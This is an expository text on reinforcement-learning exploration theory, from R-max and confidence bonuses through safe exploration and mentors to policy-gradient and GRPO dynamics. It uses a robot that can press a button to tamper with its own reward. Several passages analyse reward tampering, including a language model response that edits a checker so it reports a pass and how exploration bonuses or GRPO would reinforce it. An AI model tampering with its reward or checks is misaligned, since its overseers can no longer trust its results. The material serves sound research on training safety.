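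In a known state, the agent plans with a model of the known states in which a single extra state stands for everything else. It calculates two plans, one that earns as much as possible within the known states and one that is most likely to leave them soon. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan earns a nearly optimal return or the second has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state. This is because the best policy must often leave the known states if it doesn't earn its reward there. Each departure adds to the agent's data on an unknown state, and this can happen only a limited number of times before every state is known. The agent can stop exploring sooner if the known states already offer a nearly optimal return.

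*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two plans with one. The agent follows the best plan in a model where every unknown state-action pair gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives it forever. If this plan avoids the unknown pairs, the agent collects nearly as much reward as the model predicts, which is close to the best possible because the model is optimistic. Otherwise, the plan soon leads the agent to an unknown pair. The agent does not need to know in advance which will happen.

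In a workshop without randomness, one try is enough to treat a pair as known. With that setting, R-max presses the button by the fifth step and then acts optimally. It passes information back faster than Q-learning because it recalculates all its values whenever a pair becomes known. The recalculation also makes a low assumed maximum reward less of an obstacle. If the builders set the maximum at 1, an R-max robot that happens to press the button on its first visit to the panel keeps returning to it, while one that goes back instead works forever. With random tie-breaking, each outcome has a probability of one half.

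Both algorithms are guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to perform nearly optimally after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and the other quantities involved. A polynomial such as N³ grows far more slowly than 2^N when N is large. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, instead count the steps at which the agent's expected discounted reward from there on is more than ε below optimal, where ε is a tolerance rather than a probability of exploring. They bound this number for R-max and for Delayed Q-learning, which starts with high values and updates an entry only after a batch of tries.

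### A confidence bonus for Q-learning

R-max has to store a model of every transition. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, show that Q-learning can explore efficiently with only its table and a count for each entry. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. Every estimate starts at H, the agent always acts greedily, and each target includes a bonus:

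target = reward + estimated value of the next state + c √(H³ι / t)

Here t is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state at this step of the episode, c is a constant, and ι is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also caps the value of the next state at H. With high probability, every estimate stays at or above its true value throughout the run.

The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t) rather than 1/t, which would weight all targets equally. Early targets are too high because they use the next state's early, optimistic estimates, and equal weights would preserve that error for a long time. With this step size and H = 10, the last 100 of 1,000 targets receive about two thirds of the weight.

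Over T steps in an environment with S states and A actions, the total lost reward is at most proportional to √(H⁴SAT), up to logarithmic factors. The loss per step therefore falls towards zero as 1/√T. A refined bonus reduces H⁴ to H³, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than H² in every environment. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning that starts from zeros can lose reward in almost every episode for about the first A^(H/2) episodes. Their example is a "combination lock", a chain like the one above in which the agent must choose correctly H/2 times in a row.

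Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, extend the method to endless runs with discounting, as in the workshop. The table compares their bound on the number of poor steps with the two bounds from Strehl and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The workshop's rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1, which equals 0.5 on the original scale.

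| Method | Bound on the number of poor steps | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 8 billion |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 trillion |
| Q-learning with a confidence bonus | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁷) | 4 billion |

These bounds have to hold in the worst environment of a given size, and Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds can be too conservative in practice. The simple optimistic robot took its last worse action at step 73. The bounds are useful because they grow polynomially rather than exponentially as states are added to a chain.

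### Why finitely many tries are enough

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires infinitely many tries of each state-action pair because it guarantees convergence to the exact values with probability one. E3 and R-max guarantee only behaviour within ε of optimal with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure. The agent therefore only needs to try each pair until its sample averages are close to the true values with high probability. R-max computes its estimates from the first m tries of each pair and ignores the rest.

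Optimism also lets an agent try bad actions fewer times. The agent can stop trying an action when even a generous estimate of its value is below that of another action. It does not have to learn exactly how bad the action is, so the optimistic robot's estimate for going back could stay at 22.0.

When R-max fails, the failure can be permanent. Suppose the button gives a reward of 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. After 44 presses, there is a 1% chance that the robot has never seen the reward. If R-max treats the button as known at that point, it settles on working in that 1% of runs and never revises its estimate. A larger m makes this failure less likely, but only infinitely many tries reduce its probability to zero.

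### Novelty bonuses for large problems

In a large problem, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so plain counts don't help. Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016 to deal with this. A predictor gives each observation a probability p, which rises to p′ after one more sighting of the same observation. The pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). A large rise means the observation was unfamiliar, so the count is low. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.4 gives a count of 1. The agent receives a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the count, on top of any task reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses pseudo-counts as one of its test cases.

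Random network distillation computes an exploration bonus without estimating probabilities. It trains one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the observations the agent encounters. The trained network's error is larger on unfamiliar observations than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

These bonuses reward novelty, which is not always worth seeking out. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and running a display of random digits and colours. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so it learns nothing from watching it, and it can hear the alarm either way.

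A bonus for surprising observations nevertheless makes skipping the inspection optimal at every discount factor, because random digits never become predictable. With a count-based bonus, skipping is optimal whenever the run lasts at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing a wider mix of observations. Better training would not remove the problem, since these results describe the behaviour that maximises the bonus. One remedy is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of these information gains always favours better exploration when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent initially gives each a positive probability.

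### Novelty bonuses for language models

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, its actions are usually the tokens, or pieces of text, it produces. Almost every long response is new word for word, so the designer has to decide which differences count as novelty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the choices. Some methods reward improbable tokens, which takes little compute, but a model can raise that bonus by writing incoherent text. Others apply pseudo-counts or random network distillation to whole responses. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares these methods on a shared benchmark. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists further variants, including UCB-style bonuses that depend on a response's outcome.

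Several recent methods measure novelty in the model's internal activity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) turns each response to a prompt into a vector of 256 numbers derived from that activity, then gives a larger bonus to responses whose vectors point in directions the others barely cover. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to the activity in several layers and reports improvements over DAPO, a common training method, with every bonus tested. Outside language, *Venture* (2026) uses a novelty reward to train policies that control robots from images and instructions, so far only in simulation.

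Other results are less favourable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by retrieving paragraphs, with a small bonus for retrieving a set that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training on the task reward alone extended the model's abilities further. The comparison is not quite fair, because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. The paper also suggests that the bonus added little because the original model's searches were already so varied.

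The starting model matters for other exploration methods too. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of three model families on hard mathematics problems. Spending part of a fixed sampling budget on refining a few promising attempts mostly helped or made no difference for post-trained models, but left models that were only pretrained about the same or worse. Choraria and colleagues attribute this to the wider variety of approaches in the samples from the models that were only pretrained. Refining only a few attempts leaves that variety unexplored.

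### How soon a directed explorer tampers

In the workshop, directed exploration makes the robot press the button because it has not done so yet, and the robot needs no evidence that pressing gives a high reward. With optimistic Q-learning or E3, the robot presses the button by the sixth step, and with R-max, by the fifth. But under the GLIE schedule ε = 0.5/n(s), a robot that prefers working and going back has probably still not pressed it after a million visits to the workshop.

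If the robot presses the button early, the builders can learn from a short trial run that the button works and that the robot will use it. This only helps if they are watching and the first press does no lasting harm.

For a language model, a novelty bonus has the same effect only if the model samples a response that tampers and the bonus treats it as new. To avoid rewarding useless variety, *ExTra* (2026) compares each response with earlier ones to the same prompt and adds a novelty bonus only if the task reward is positive. A failed attempt at tampering therefore earns no bonus. But a response that changes the checker so that it reports a pass also gets a positive task reward. The first such response will probably look unlike the earlier solutions, and in that case it also earns the novelty bonus.

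## Deciding when not to try every action

The exploration methods described so far all lead an agent to try actions it has neglected, either randomly or deliberately. Sometimes an agent does better to leave an action untried. The action may cause irreparable damage, or the agent may lose more reward by learning about it than it can expect to gain.

### An action with no way back

Suppose the robot's power cable runs through the panel, and a third action there cuts it. The robot then stops for good and receives a reward of 0 on every later step. Its new state is absorbing, meaning no action leads out of it. A single such state violates the communicating assumption, because the robot can no longer return to the workshop.

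Cutting the cable has a Q* of 0 and pressing the button has a Q* of 26.3, so a robot that knew Q* would leave the cable alone. But a robot that explores under a GLIE schedule eventually cuts it with probability one. If ε = 0.5/n(s) and cutting is never the greedy action, the robot cuts the cable on its n-th visit to the panel with probability 1/(6n). These probabilities sum to infinity, and the chance that the cable is still intact after a million visits is about 9%.

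After the cut, the convergence theorem covers only the state in which the robot is stuck. The robot's estimates there converge to the correct value of 0, and its behaviour is optimal because its actions no longer make any difference.

Resets between episodes restore the assumption. If someone mends the cable and puts the robot back in the workshop after every episode, the robot can cut the cable as often as the theorem requires and learn that cutting is worth nothing. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version for agents that otherwise run without interruption. A human brings the agent back from an irreversible state, either at the agent's request or automatically. Resets help only if they undo all the harm. A simulator can do this, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that a self-driving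 car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate learning without resets with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart before it chooses. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, because trying an untried action risks permanently low reward, while avoiding it risks missing permanently high reward.

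### What asymptotic optimality demands

A weaker goal is for the agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal for a given class of environments. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the value of the agent's policy converges to the optimal value in every environment in the class. The weak version requires this only on average over time, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever if they become rare enough. The robot with the cut cable meets both standards, since no policy could do better from its position.

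Even this modest goal can be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible.

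The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These include environments that are not Markov decision processes, where the outcome of an action may depend on the entire history.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the true environment no course of action comes close to earning the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. The workshop satisfies it: if pressing the button counts as the maximum reward, the best policy earns only about 53% of what constant maximum reward would be worth.

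The main step of the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma, which states that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent carries out every computable plan from that situation infinitely often. Suppose instead that the agent carries out some plan only nine times. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent carries out the plan a tenth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never does so, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. But in the second environment it keeps passing up the maximum reward for something clearly worse, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal there.

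If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. A similar theorem holds for weak asymptotic optimality, with "inaccessible" replaced by a condition on how often the opportunities arise.

Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusions apply to every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, even where the No Heaven Assumption fails. One is Inq, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

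The theorem puts no bound on when the destruction happens. Incapacity also doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. A chess program that cannot destroy itself fits the formal definition, though Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. The argument applies only to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. If the designers can tell the agent that no hidden paradise exists, it has less reason to keep testing everything.

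The theorem does not cover most practical learners, because they are not asymptotically optimal in so large a class of environments. Epsilon-greedy exploration, for instance, can miss features of an environment that appear at increasingly long intervals. The robot with the power cable still reaches the same outcome, because infinite visitation alone is enough to cause it.

The theorem covers harmless and unwanted events as well as fatal ones. For example, if the event is "the agent presses its reward button", an asymptotically optimal agent eventually either presses it or loses the opportunity to.

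### When finding out costs too much

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up on asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. It needs no separate exploration rule because it tries an unfamiliar action when the expected value of the information exceeds the reward it forgoes.

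Suppose the original workshop robot knows everything except whether the button gives 5 or 0. Always working is worth 10. Going to press the button is worth 23.7 if the button gives 5, and 8.1 if it gives nothing and the robot returns to work. The trip is worthwhile only if the robot assigns at least a 12% probability to the button giving 5. At 10%, the robot keeps working forever, because it learns nothing about the button by working. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 1.3%. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) makes the general point that Bayesian agents can miss the optimum even when there are finitely many possible environments, all deterministic and with positive prior probability.

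A Bayesian agent can also give up on an action it has already tried. Rothschild studied this in 1974 in a two-armed bandit, where even an optimal policy can settle on the worse arm with positive probability, as Fudenberg and He (2026) recount in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and a reward of 0 the rest of the time. The agent's prior probability that the risky arm is good is 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.9. Each reward of 1 from the risky arm multiplies the odds that it is good by 4, and each reward of 0 divides them by 4.

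- At the start, the expected payment from either arm is 0.5. The agent tries the risky arm, since it might learn something useful.
- After one failure, the probability that the arm is good is 20%, and its expected payment is 0.32. Another try still pays, because it raises the agent's expected discounted reward by about 0.11 compared with switching to the safe arm for good.
- After two failures, the probability is about 6% and the expected payment is 0.24. Even the best plan that includes another try now loses about 0.24, so the agent switches to the safe arm. The safe arm teaches it nothing, so it never switches back.

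In general, the agent stops trying the risky arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by two. If the risky arm is good, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. The agent then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of an average of 0.8, even though it reasoned correctly.

This agent never tries both arms infinitely often. If the risky arm is bad, the agent abandons it with probability one. If the risky arm is good, the agent either abandons it or uses it forever and never tries the safe arm. An agent can therefore be optimal under its own beliefs without satisfying infinite visitation.

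More patience makes the mistake rarer, as the table shows for the same two arms.

| Discount factor | Lead of failures at which the agent stops | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

Later work showed that the problem is widespread. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) calls it well known that when the arms are independent, an agent that discounts future rewards always has some chance of settling on a worse arm. The discounting is essential to this result, because Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete in the undiscounted version of the optimal rule, according to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019).

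Learning can also fade out when the agent has a continuous range of actions. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, analyse agents whose beliefs drift towards a point where the best action reveals nothing. The agent learns less from each step as its beliefs approach that point, so the beliefs can converge there without the agent discovering the truth. The result covers agents that care only a little about the future.

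Fudenberg and He prove that for a broad class of priors, the average reward lost through incomplete learning goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. They also show that this can fail for other priors. In one example, an agent gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B always pays 0, and spreads the remaining 10% over all other possibilities. B actually always pays 1, but the agent chooses A forever at every discount factor. A single payment other than 0.5 from A would refute the hypothesis without the agent giving up reward to try B, so the agent keeps choosing A and waits for one. That payment never comes, and each payment of 0.5 makes the agent more confident in the false hypothesis.

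Bayesian agents can stop exploring in general environments too, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in view of their theorem. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never changing. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action immediately is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the agent never tries it again, even if the change comes at step 101.

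### Exploring only where the agent can return

A Bayesian agent's caution depends on its prior, and a badly chosen prior could lead the robot to cut its cable. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead restricts the agent directly to policies that preserve its ability to get back. The agent can still use an ordinary exploration bonus to choose among these policies. Finding the best policy under the exact restriction is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large problems is unlikely to exist. The paper's practical algorithm searches a smaller set of policies, which guarantees safety but may explore less well than the full set would allow.

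An agent that avoids irreversible actions gives up all the outcomes that only those actions can lead to, good or bad. It also needs to know enough about its environment to judge whether an action is reversible before taking it.

In the workshop, this restriction would protect the cable but not the reward counter. Pressing the button counts as safe because it returns the robot to the workshop. The restriction concerns the robot's ability to move between states, which tampering does not reduce.

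### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also let someone more knowledgeable choose its exploratory actions. Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian agent called Mentee that sometimes hands control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In the limit, its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's.

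Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

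Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other behaviour has no such guarantee. If it wrongly predicts that an untested action will yield high reward, it can take that action without consulting the mentor. A Mentee-like robot could press the button based on its own predictions, even if its mentor only ever works.

Asking for help doesn't always let an agent become independent safely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this positive result to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets, showing that the agent's average shortfall relative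 to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. The result depends on local generalization, meaning that knowledge about one state carries over to similar states. The agent asks when its current state is unlike any it has seen before.

These guarantees compare the agent with the mentor rather than with the optimal policy. Kosoy's 2019 method gives a stronger guarantee in environments with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The agent can still approach optimal reward if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

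### Pessimism about the unknown

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with pessimism, the reverse of the optimism used by the methods in the previous section. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, or when every policy has a worst-case result of zero.

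As with Mentee, the agent's policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about events that have never happened and that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes a given event of this kind before the mentor does.

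The proof compares the true model with an altered copy in which all rewards are zero once the event has happened. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough, the altered copy probably stays among the models that the agent considers. In the worst case, causing the event then brings no further reward, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

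Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. In the workshop, "someone presses the button" could be such an event. If the mentor never presses it, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably never will either, even if its builders have never thought about tampering. But the protection ends once the mentor has pressed the button, because the event then has a precedent. The theorem also requires every reward to be positive, so the builders would first have to add a constant to the workshop's rewards.

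The required pessimism can be extreme. The bound on the failure probability is (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the doctored model. If that prior is one in a million, the bound falls to 1% only when the agent's models cover all but one part in 100 million of its beliefs. Computing the agent's policy is intractable except with very simple sets of models. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealised agent, and approximations may not preserve it.

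A pessimistic agent can choose the better action more often than its mentor does. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads exceeds one half at every level of pessimism. Both actions have precedents, so the agent can prefer the one with the higher reward.

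## Checking which actions policy-gradient training will try

Most of the methods so far learn values and choose actions by comparing them. Policy-gradient methods instead directly adjust the probabilities of sampled actions according to the reward those actions brought. Two of these methods, PPO and GRPO, dominate reinforcement learning for language models, according to Yang and colleagues. The basic forms of PPO and GRPO have no separate exploration schedule. The agent samples actions from its current policy, so the probabilities that training adjusts also determine what it tries next.

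### The softmax policy and its update

A softmax policy stores a score θ(a) for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

The sum runs over all actions b. This is the Boltzmann formula from the section on schedules, with learned scores in place of βQ. When the agent takes action a and receives the reward r, the plain policy gradient changes the scores as follows:

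θ(a) ← θ(a) + α (1 − π(a)) r

θ(b) ← θ(b) − α π(b) r, for every other action b

On average, this step points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In a problem with many states, a tabular softmax policy has separate scores for each state, and the return after the action replaces r.

The scores stay finite, so every action always has a positive probability. As with the schedules, whether an action is tried infinitely often depends on whether its probabilities sum to infinity.

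### How fast an untried action fades

Suppose the workshop is a two-armed bandit, with a single state in which working gives a reward of 1 and pressing the button gives a reward of 5. Let q be the current probability of pressing, and suppose the robot keeps working and receives a reward of r each time.

Each step of work raises the score for working by αqr and lowers the score for pressing by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 2αqr. When q is small, 1/q is almost equal to e^gap. The step therefore multiplies 1/q by about 1 + 2αqr, which adds about 2αr to it. After n steps of work,

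1/q ≈ 1/q₀ + 2αrn

where q₀ is the starting probability. For large n, q is about 1/(2αrn). These probabilities have an infinite sum, just like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the robot eventually presses the button with probability one.

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the scores. It adds αr/π(a) to the score of the sampled action and leaves the other scores unchanged. The gap widens by at least αr on every step, however small q has become, so q falls roughly as q₀e^(−αrn). These probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that the robot never presses.

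The table shows q for a step size of 0.1 when both actions start at 50%.

| Steps of work in a row | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 18% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 × 10^−44 |
| Sum over all steps | infinite | about 5 |

With the natural gradient, the robot has a 0.2% chance of working at every step, starting with the first. A step size of 1 raises that chance to 41%, even though pressing gives five times as much reward as working.

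Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove the same contrast for any number of actions, assuming positive rewards without noise. They suppose the agent samples one action forever, and measure how fast the total probability of the other actions falls. It falls like 1/n under the plain gradient and exponentially under the natural gradient. They also prove that the natural gradient has a positive probability of settling on any given action. A method that divides each gradient by its length fails in the same way.

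The methods that fail are the faster ones when the agent knows the exact gradient. The 2021 paper proves that, in a broad class of methods that learn only from their own samples, any method that converges faster than 1/n has some chance of settling on the wrong action. The paper suggests that this is why practitioners often need several random seeds, since PPO is commonly interpreted as a form of natural gradient. If five independent robots use the natural gradient with a step size of 1, the chance that none of them ever presses is about 1%.

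It is unclear which rate describes language model training. The 1/n rate for the plain gradient may not apply, because most such training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and can keep steps large even when the gradient is small.

### How much the infinite-time guarantee is worth

For bandits, the plain policy gradient can meet the GLIE conditions without an exploration schedule. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) report that with a small enough constant step size, the agent tries every action infinitely often while its policy converges to the best one. *Small steps no more* extends the convergence result to every constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward. The agent then still tries the best action infinitely often, but with more than two actions, the proof does not rule out that it eventually stops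 trying some of the others. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves convergence at any fixed learning rate in a continuous-time model, also assuming that no two actions have the same average reward.

The wait can still be very long. In the two-armed workshop, the chance that the robot has not pressed after n steps shrinks like n to the power of −1/(2αr). This is n^−5 with a step size of 0.1, but only 1/√n with a step size of 1, which makes the average wait for the first press infinite. Simulations in *Small steps no more* show a similar pattern with four actions and noisy rewards. All ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from optimal at a step size of 100, and three were at 1,000.

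Baudry, Johnson and colleagues show in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* that, with two actions, the total reward lost grows only logarithmically with the length of the run if the step size is somewhat below the difference between the actions' average rewards. They also construct a bandit where the loss grows much faster when the step size is above that threshold. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the better one gives 1 or −1. A few unlucky rewards of −1 can make the better action so improbable that the agent never returns to it within the run. Choosing the other action doesn't restore that probability, because a reward of 0 leaves the scores unchanged. With a difference of 0.1 and a step size of 0.2, the loss grows roughly like the square root of the number of steps.

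With many actions, the step size may have to be even smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation with two good actions of nearly equal value and many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it unevenly. Unless the step size is about as small as the square of the difference between their values, the algorithm comes to favor one of them at random and may keep favoring the worse one for a very long time.

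Even an agent that follows the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples learns slowly about an improbable action, because that action's share of the gradient is proportional to its probability. In the workshop with a step size of 0.1, an action whose reward is 4 higher than the usual action's needs about 12,500 exact steps to become the usual choice if it starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 125 million if it starts at 1 in 100 million.

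Such delays can compound in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs environments where the number of exact gradient steps needed to converge is at least the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). This happens even with a benign initial policy and starting states spread well enough for exploration.

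### Subtracting a baseline

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline b from the reward, using r − b in place of r in the update. If b does not depend on the sampled action, the average update stays the same. In the derivation above, however, b affects whether the untried action becomes less likely. While the robot keeps working, the untried action's probability q falls if b is below the reward for working, rises if b is above it, and stays constant if the two are equal.

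Baselines are usually used to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that they also affect how readily a policy commits to an action. They ran the natural gradient 100 times on a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 makes even the worse action's reward positive, so trying that action makes the policy more likely to try it again. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because every update would then favour the better action.

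Chung and colleagues also found a three-action bandit in which the baseline with the lowest variance can lead to the wrong action, while a higher baseline with more variance always leads to the right one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline makes the natural gradient converge to an optimal policy by making the updates less aggressive, even though their variance remains unbounded.

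### Groups in which every sample earns the same reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculates its baseline from a group of samples. For each prompt, the model writes G responses, and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the response's advantage, which replaces r in the update. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

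If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes no gradient. In a group of 16, this happens when the model fails all 16 attempts at a task or succeeds at all 16. If one response earns 1 and the other 15 earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. A rare success on a task that the model otherwise fails therefore gets a large weight in the update.

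GRPO can make a behaviour more likely through its own reward only if the behaviour appears in a group of responses and earns more than the group's average. If a response tampers with its reward to earn full marks, GRPO reinforces the tampering strongly when the honest attempts in the group fail, but reinforces nothing when they all earn full marks too.

### Counting the expected tries in a finite run

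Training runs are finite, so the practical question is how many times a behaviour will appear. If each response shows it with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G responses contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

Multiplying the probability that a group contains the behaviour by the number of groups gives the expected number of groups that contain it. The table shows this number for 20,000 groups of 16 responses, or 320,000 responses, with p held constant.

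| Probability per response | Chance per group | Expected groups | Chance that the run contains it at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 2,970 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 32 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.32 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000016% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

For small p, the chance that a group of G responses includes the behaviour is close to Gp, so the total number of responses matters more than how training divides them into groups. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires about 3/p responses. With 320,000 responses, p must therefore be at least about 1 in 107,000.

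Very small probabilities arise easily in language models, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a behaviour requires four unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

The probability usually differs between prompts, so the expected number of groups containing the behaviour is the sum of each group's chance of containing it. A behaviour that appears in half the responses to one prompt in 5,000, and never elsewhere, also averages 1 in 10,000. But about four of 20,000 groups would contain it, compared with 32 if the probability were the same for every prompt.

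Training also changes p. For the plain gradient on two actions, adding up the probabilities from the earlier formula gives the expected number of tries over n samples, as long as none has yet changed the policy:

ln(1 + 2αrnq₀) / (2αr)

With αr at 0.1 and an initial probability q₀ of 1 in 10,000, a million samples give about 15 expected tries, compared with 100 if the probability stayed constant. With q₀ at 1 in 100 million, both calculations give about 0.01, because the probability barely falls over a million samples. In a language model, responses share parameters, so p can also rise when training reinforces a similar response.

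In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how an output's starting probability affects learning. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, and neither did models that had almost no chance of producing the quote. Clay and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.5% to a lack of successful samples. That may not be the whole explanation, since 1,000 samples at that rate should contain about five successes, and the two models also differed in size.

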